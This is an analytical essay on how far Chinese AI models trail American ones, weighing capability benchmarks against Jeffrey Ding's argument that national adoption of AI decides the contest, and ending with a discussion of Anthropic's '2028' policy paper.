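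Ding had seen no Chinese paper on a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI had used this technique to turn GPT-3 into something like ChatGPT. Ding warned that his survey stopped in 2022 and that he might have missed a paper. He also suspected that the technique depended on engineering knowledge that papers leave out. But in March 2023, three months before the interview, a group at Tsinghua University had released a chatbot model called ChatGLM-6B. Its developers listed human feedback among their training methods, so Chinese engineers had quickly acquired any unwritten knowledge the technique required.

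Ding also said that open-source methods, which let outsiders find and fix a model's problems, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". This was already wrong. His own survey described GLM-130B, released in August 2022, as an open-source model, although its developers screened applicants before giving them access. ChatGLM-6B was also open, according to a timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Open release has since become the usual strategy of the leading Chinese laboratories. Baidu had kept its models closed but later released the weights of some of its best. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

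His third claim was that censorship would push companies away from public chatbots and towards business software, because a chatbot that discussed Tiananmen could get its maker into serious trouble. Censorship did burden companies, but so many have still launched public services that ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* uses the government's register of them to study the industry.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, and found that it agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A company can apparently satisfy Chinese censors without restricting its model as much for foreign users.

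When Ding gave the interview, the internet regulator's strict draft rules on generative AI were still under discussion. He expected officials to soften them, and they did in July.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to get ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) disputed this the next month in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that Chinese language models were behind, depended heavily on American research and faced much stricter rules at home. They cited Chinese researchers who put the lag at two or three years or more, and compared China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

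They were right that China was not about to take the lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. But Chinese models trailed the best American ones by less than the two or three years a reader might have inferred from the article. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a Chinese model passed it on the ECI in May 2024, 14 months later.

The slipstream argument also may not apply to a follower that has learned to make its own advances. A follower that depends on published research will slow down if the leader does, but by early 2025 there was good evidence that some Chinese laboratories could make advances of their own.

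### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and reported that it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, on mathematics, programming and reasoning. OpenAI had shown an early version of o1 in September 2024 and released the finished model on 5 December. The lag was four months measured from the early version, or about six and a half weeks measured from the finished one.

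R1 came close to matching o1, scoring about 139 on the ECI, compared with 143 for o1 and 137 for the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI had not published its training method, so DeepSeek's researchers had to work out much of their own. They trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check, which needs far fewer human ratings. Ding had thought that Chinese laboratories lacked this kind of "conceptual and engineering" innovation.

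After the release, American technology stocks lost about US$1 trillion, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Part of the shock came from a reported training cost of US$5.6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model on which it built R1, and covered only V3's final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the price of the chips. Comparing it with an American laboratory's whole budget was therefore misleading.

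DeepSeek said it had used H800s, export-compliant Nvidia chips, but some Americans suspected that it had more and better chips. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models since 2024. The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate its costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". The US$5.6 million figure and the accusation could both be accurate, since a training run can be cheap because someone else paid for the research behind it.

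Ding had warned against overestimating Chinese AI, but before R1 many Americans were underestimating it. According to Stanford HAI, specialists had been following DeepSeek, but people in the wider American discussion did not expect its success. American Affairs argues that many Americans had grown complacent and thought China incapable of breakthroughs of its own, but also that the reaction to R1 overstated DeepSeek's technical advances. Ding's warning was sound in 2021, when newspapers were admiring WuDao. By 2024 it was a poor guide, because people who automatically discounted Chinese announcements were likely to miss the ones that deserved attention.

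Chinese models still lagged behind American ones after R1. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates", so NIST had a political reason to welcome the result. But Epoch AI also found that at the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. It put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

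### DeepSeek V4: two months or eight?

DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April 2026. Depending on the tests, V4 was anywhere from two to eight months behind.

DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that V4 was consistent with existing estimates of a seven-month American lead. Seven months is also Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. One of the fellows, Chris McGuire, thought the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up their research.

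CAISI (2026) made a new measurement and put the lag at about eight months. It tested V4 on nine sets of tasks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a method that psychologists use for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

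p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The method finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

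V4's level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. Some of CAISI's individual results help to explain the difference:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
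| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

V4 did well on familiar public tests and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions have spread across the internet, and this is harder to do for a private test. The public tests were also too easy to separate the models. If the leading model scores 99 percent, a much weaker rival can score almost as high.

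CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests, which was an awkward result for American companies. But its figure also depends on how it chose to weight the results. Cybersecurity makes up a fifth of the total, which might not matter to a company that wants a model for office work.

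### When to start counting

According to Epoch AI (2026), the most capable open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. That is half of CAISI's figure, perhaps partly because the two organizations start counting from different points.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the leading American model was at most one point better. It then averages the resulting lags across all days. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 instead counts from GPT-5's release date.

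Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and it scored 149.9 on the ECI. GPT-5, released exactly eight months earlier, had scored 150.0. American models stayed at about that level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025. GLM-5.1 was therefore eight months behind measured from GPT-5's release, but less than five months behind measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

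Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The longer one is closer to the time a Chinese laboratory needed to reach a known target, while the shorter one is how long American users had been able to get something better.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third in the world soon after its release, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

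The scaling01 analysis measured K3's lag on two general indexes. On the index from the company Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index consists of short programming tasks and agent tasks. On the ECI, which accounts for each test's difficulty, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The ECI score was preliminary and based on only a few tests, but the commentator preferred it as a measure of general ability. Moonshot's own list of tests had leaned towards images and agents, with little advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

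K3 was much weaker at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test, those American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what the models could do rather than what the public could get them to do.

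Earlier Chinese models had trailed by less on simpler hacking tasks. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the UK institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap was longer on extended attacks, the kind of task K3 later did badly on.

The main estimates for 2026 are:

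| Source | Chinese or open-weight models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, April | Its own choice | 3–6 |
| CAISI | V4, April | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May | ECI | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and V4 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
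| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |

On broad tests, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were probably four to eight months behind. The lag had probably shrunk since 2025, because the UK institute used the same measure throughout and found a decline. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the gap lower, saying it has fallen from 12–14 months to two or three. It argues from this that restricting chips can't preserve an American lead. Two or three months is plausible for everyday programming but too low for difficult or unfamiliar work.

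DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have each had China's best model on some measure since late 2025, and Gul counts dozens of strong developers. If DeepSeek has a bad year, another company may succeed, so the national lag depends less on any one of them.

### Gaps measured in percent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Stanford's annual AI report put Anthropic's best model just 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026, according to Osmonbekov. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

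A small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference of 4 percent. K2.6's score was between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were then eight and five months old. The original GPT-4 of 2023 scores only 20 percent below GPT-5.5, though people who have used both would not call it four-fifths as capable. Percentage differences in ECI scores have no clear meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

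Changes over time are more informative. Bloomberg's figure fell from over 10 percent to 6 percent, which suggests that Chinese models were catching up, unless both countries' models were getting close to the maximum score on its tests.

### Training on American answers

Distillation could explain some of the gain. The US agencies say that Chinese companies bought subscriptions to American models in bulk to train on the answers. scaling01 noticed that measured progress had been faster at Chinese laboratories than at American ones since about autumn 2025, and suggested distillation as one cause, but admitted that the timing was weak evidence. Followers also have an easier job because they know which methods are worth trying.

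Chinese engineers have also made advances of their own. One analyst told Osmonbekov that they had greatly reduced the compute needed for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each piece of text to all the others. Having less compute gave them a strong reason to look for ways to use it more efficiently.

Distillation might also explain why K3 was so uneven, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so Moonshot would have had fewer good answers about hacking to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking skills.

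If Chinese laboratories do rely on distillation, they can come close to the American frontier but can't pass it by that method alone. American companies could also lengthen the lag by blocking it. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

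### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April, and then gave it only to selected organisations. Counting from when staff got access adds six weeks to any lag behind that model. Chinese companies hold things back too, as MiniMax did with some abilities of its M4 model, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. scaling01 thought it was larger, because American laboratories had finished stronger models that they were reluctant to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the July comparison with K3 is out of date.

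scaling01 used Mythos Preview to estimate the forward-looking lag. If Chinese progress continues at its recent rate, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Zhipu, could get there by the end of December 2026, after almost nine months. Measured from the day Anthropic's own staff began using the model, the lag would be 10 to 12 months, about twice as long as K3's backward-looking lag on the same index.

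## Whether invention or adoption decides the contest

A lead of a few months in AI models matters more the faster a country can turn a better model into wealth and military strength. Since the 2018 report, Ding has argued that companies and armies usually need decades to learn how to use one, and that most comparisons of China and the United States therefore measure the wrong thing. He made this case to scholars in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), and in 2023 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the Senate Intelligence Committee.

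### From invention to growth

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding describes three traits of general-purpose technologies such as electricity: they keep improving, they are used in many industries, and they pay off only after people in those industries make complementary inventions. In the United States, electricity raised productivity about four decades after the first dynamos, once engineers had improved power generation, factory owners had reorganised their plants and manufacturers had designed refrigerators and washing machines. A country that invents such a technology can therefore fall behind one that uses it more widely.

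Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to make advances that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread existing advances through its economy. In his testimony to the commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) accepted that the two often go together, because inventors have a head start in using what they invent. But countries also rely on foreign inventions. He cited an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries. He also cited a study in which research spending and patents tracked later productivity less closely than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated.

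Analysts who compare China with the United States mostly count research spending, papers and patents, which measure innovation capacity. Ding pointed out that the commission's own 2022 report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. That proves little, since an author can discuss diffusion without using the word. His better example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which supported its warning about China with figures on breakthrough papers and start-up funding. If China is much better at inventing than at spreading inventions, such figures make its future growth look more certain than it is. Ding calls this imbalance a "diffusion deficit".

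Ding relies mainly on two historical cases. In the late nineteenth century, the United States did not dominate invention in new industries such as electricity and chemicals. In his account, it outgrew Britain and Germany because its firms used machine tools in almost every branch of manufacturing and adopted European advances. The Soviet Union after 1945 had many excellent scientists, but its economy was slow to use their discoveries, and observers who judged it by its scientific strengths overestimated it.

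Both cases fit the theory, but the countries differed in more than diffusion. America had a huge domestic market, and Soviet central planning would have held back growth regardless of what Soviet laboratories produced. The Soviet Union also remained a nuclear superpower for four decades despite its weak economy. Ding told both hearings that his argument was about economic growth, and that analysts might be right to put innovation first when judging military power or control of supply chains. Military power and supply chains are a large part of Washington's concern about Chinese AI.

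### How large is the deficit?

To measure China's deficit, Ding took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and sorted its indicators into two groups. For example, the quality of a country's top three universities counted as innovation capacity, and links between universities and businesses counted as diffusion capacity. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

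| Average world ranking | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation and 20 places behind on diffusion. The United States also had a diffusion deficit, ranking 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, but China's deficit was 33 places. Averaging rankings is a crude method because the distance between 10th and 20th place may be tiny on one indicator and huge on another. Ding also decided which indicators measured innovation and which measured diffusion, though he would have had to classify many of them differently to remove China's deficit.

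Ding's more specific figures are old. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) reported that American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of more than 85 percent in 2018, over double the Chinese rate. Cloud computing, or renting computers over the internet, is the easiest way for a company to use AI without buying hardware. Ding blamed the gap partly on Chinese censorship and rules requiring data to stay in the country, which made it hard for small businesses to use foreign services. State-owned companies were also reluctant to let anyone else hold their data. In 2026 he still put China's rate at half the American one, but gave no date for the figure.

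The university figures Ding gave in his 2023 interview with *Asterisk* need correcting. He recalled that about 100 Chinese universities and 400 American ones had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, but his written testimony gives 29 and 159, using data from 2020 and 2021. The written figures are worse for China, with more than five American universities for every Chinese one instead of four. But they are an odd measure of diffusion, because Ding wanted to know how many universities could train ordinary engineers to adapt a finished model, and a college can teach that without employing anyone who publishes at conferences.

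Some technologies, including mobile payments, have spread very quickly in China. Ding attributes this to shoppers needing no training to pay by phone and to China having no well-established credit card system to displace. Industrial robots and business software, which require skilled staff and years of experience with earlier versions, spread slowly there, and in 2023 he expected AI to do the same.

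Robots now look like a poor example of slow adoption in China. The country had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China also had about 16 percent more robots per working-age person. Factory robots don't necessarily use AI, but the figures show that evidence of slow adoption from 2018 or 2020 can't be assumed to hold today.

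### What a measure of adoption would do to the 2018 index

None of the eight measures in the AIPI counted companies or people who used AI. Ding's later theory is therefore a criticism of his own index as well as of the American commissions. If adoption decides the contest, the figures for practitioners in his 2019 testimony matter more than those for experts. Ding has since cited China's smaller pool of practitioners as a bottleneck.

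Adding adoption to the index would not necessarily lower China's score. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. CSIS converts these rates into about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million Americans. The AIPI measures shares of world totals, so a fifth driver based on the number of users would favour China by 2.6 to 1 and narrow the overall gap, while one based on rates would favour the United States. Rates suit Ding's argument about productivity, because a country becomes more productive when a larger share of its workers use a technology well. Totals better indicate market size and how much data users produce.

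### Who uses AI more?

CSIS compares Microsoft's estimate with two surveys of organisations, by the software company SAS and the consultancy McKinsey, and finds that they contradict one another. A newer survey by the accounting firm KPMG, reported in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), compares Chinese companies with a worldwide sample.

| Survey | What it counted | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
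| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% (United States) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% (United States) |
| KPMG, October 2026 | Companies with AI agents in their technology departments | 81% | 69% (worldwide) |

Chinese companies do better in these surveys than Chinese people do in Microsoft's estimate. This may be partly because many of the survey respondents work at large firms. In the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (Deloitte and HKU, 2026), which surveyed just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44 percent worked at firms with more than 5,000 employees. Ding's claim is mostly about small firms. He cited a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized businesses had begun using data-based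 prediction to improve their work, and a survey with so many respondents from large companies can't show whether that has changed.

Microsoft's estimate has a different weakness because it relies on anonymous data from the company's own platforms, which cover parts of China poorly, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The American figure is more reliable and has risen to 31.3 percent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). That put the United States 21st in the world, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 percent. Ding is clearly right that the country with the best models need not be the one that uses them most.

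AI use is also growing fast in China. In a survey by the recruitment platform Zhaopin, Peking University and others, 47.8 percent of Chinese professionals said they used AI every day, up more than 16 points in a year. But employees can use chatbots daily without making their employer more productive. In a September 2026 survey of 205 executives in China, almost half of the companies said returns on AI were below expectations, and many could not clearly calculate those returns (Yicai Global, *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026).

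This fits the history of electricity, in which companies bought the technology first and worked out how to organise around it later. Some Chinese companies have begun to reorganise around AI. Zhaopin and Peking University found that 13.4 percent had added "digital employees" to their official headcount and set performance targets for them, although about half of companies had vague rules, or none, on who owns what AI produces.

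The Chinese government has made adoption an explicit aim. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not pursuing artificial general intelligence. The State Council's AI+ Initiative calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Officials could calculate that rate by counting people, companies or devices, so they will have as much room to declare success as they had with the "core" AI industry. The targets still show that Beijing accepts much of Ding's theory. He noted that Chinese commentators, too, attribute the rise of Britain and America to their productivity after industrial revolutions.

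Chinese AI developers also lean towards industrial uses. RAND, an American research organisation, compared 1,181 AI developers in China and the United States in a report reproduced in Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. Chinese firms were more concentrated in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and American firms in software, health care and cybersecurity. The study covers companies that build AI, so it doesn't show how many factories have bought their products.

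If factories adopt AI widely, they may also help China invent. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* says the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported that AI in Chinese factories and logistics networks produces data that developers use to improve their models. Ding has always said that innovation and diffusion overlap. If each strengthens the other this much, a country with a diffusion deficit may not keep its lead in innovation, and one that adopts quickly may catch up in both.

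### Chinese models inside American companies

Companies outside China are also adopting Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen found that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones.

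Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. IANS (2026), in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least US$5,000 to run.

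Three companies are too few to represent the American economy, and the chairmen conceded that much of the use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not include their use.

On Ding's theory, this is good for the United States because American firms benefit from a foreign invention for free, much as their predecessors did with European chemistry. The chairmen instead see a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a US$5 billion programme to remove it. They reported that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system.

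The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so it risks losing only the next version. Hidden flaws are a more serious worry, because developers can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

These companies' choices also suggest that, for customer service, a lag of a few months matters less to them than price. American businesses can buy the best model in the world, but some choose one that is months behind because it costs less. A bank defending itself against hackers might choose differently.

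### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, takes nearly the opposite view of how much a lead matters. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to have arrived by 2028. It argues that compute will decide who leads, because talent, data and clever algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As models do more of the research, they help build their successors, and the lead grows. Anthropic also argues that a government could deploy a new military capability, such as control of drone swarms, "in weeks, not years".

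The paper then describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens export controls and stops distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. In the other, it does neither, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and Beijing spreads them through its economy and armed forces faster than democracies spread theirs.

Anthropic lists adoption as one of four fronts in the competition, and accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them better. Anthropic and Ding mainly disagree about how long adoption takes and which country would be better at it.

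Ding replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which picks out seven of the paper's assumptions and compares the company to a church. He first criticized the paper's date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding read the new paper as postponing that date, and said he had been hearing that such AI was two years away since he entered the field in 2017. That is a fair warning about forecasts, but the paper's forecast that such AI will "have arrived" by 2028 is compatible with its arriving in 2027, and Ding was writing before Amodei's original period had ended.

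His claim about speed was better supported. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he found slow adoption in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the time needed to develop and test new equipment. Improving a drone that soldiers already fly is much easier than reorganising an army around AI. But war makes armies adopt technology faster, so peacetime experience may understate how quickly they can change.

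Ding next disputed that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good, citing China's low use of cloud computing. He also cited his own research, which found China well behind at sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. This is a better answer to Amodei's 2025 essay than to the 2028 paper. The essay argued that China could probably direct more talent and money to military AI. In the paper, faster Chinese adoption is part of a scenario that Anthropic wants to prevent and doesn't claim is inevitable.

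Ding did not deny that compute matters for building the best models, but he argued that the case for export controls depends on how soon AI transforms national power. The controls give China a reason to develop its own advanced chips and rebuild its supply chains beyond American reach. If the transformation comes within two years, that incentive hardly matters, because China would not have time to finish. If it takes ten years or more, the controls could do more harm than good.

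The two sides also differ on safety, the Oxford group's original reason for studying China. Anthropic warns that a close race would tempt companies to skip precautions, as Dafoe had in 2018. Ding was "not convinced" that a large American lead would be safer. He cited a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, under some conditions, more competitors make the outcome safer once capabilities are high. In 2019, however, he had told the commission that America's lead gave it time to be careful. Anthropic now similarly writes that a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

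Anthropic would profit from tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and Ding has staked his academic reputation on the argument that diffusion is slow, but these interests don't show which of them is right.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

A reader who admired Ding's book raised the most serious objection in a comment below the newsletter. The reader thought Ding had dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself and so bring enormous progress in a short time. Ding had given the subject one paragraph. He described an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing conditions in which AI agents could work well. Ding asked how long it would take a whole economy or army to make such changes.

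The example also supports his critics. AI can speed up AI research once only a handful of companies have reorganised themselves, and OpenAI's engineers had already done so on a small scale. No earlier general-purpose technology could do that. Electricity could not design better dynamos or work out where a factory's machines should go. A sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the redesign that adoption requires, including writing the software that connects it to a company's old records. In that case, the decades electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

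Model scores have risen faster since reasoning models arrived, which supports Anthropic's view of capabilities. Adoption has been just as quick in one field, software security. The makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Attackers can move quickly too. According to the House chairmen, someone used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026. An attacker needs only one working method, while a government trying to make workers more productive has to change millions of workplaces. "Weeks, not years" is therefore believable for hacking, which needs few people, but much less so for a whole army or economy.

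One finding in the chairmen's report is also a problem for Anthropic's argument about compute. In September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Zhipu had far less compute than its American rivals. Anthropic would probably attribute this result to distillation and smuggled chips, which it wants the government to stop. But as long as distillation and smuggling continue, a large advantage in compute does not guarantee a long lead.

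Faster AI progress alone can't settle the dispute, because Ding could be wrong about when transformative AI arrives and still be right that it spreads slowly. A better test would compare similar organisations, some using the newest American model and others a Chinese one that is six months older. If Anthropic is right, those with the newer model should outperform the others within a year or so, in ordinary industries as well as in software. If Ding is right, the model will matter less than how well each organisation has trained its staff and reorganised its work, and national productivity will rise slowly even after most people use AI every day.

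The time between a model's release and its first measurable effect on output would show whether AI is speeding up its own adoption. If that time gets shorter with each generation of models, in hospitals and factories as well as software companies, Ding's historical cases will be a much weaker guide to AI. If models keep improving but the time stays the same, a lead of several months will be worth little outside fields such as hacking, where a few people can use a new model immediately.
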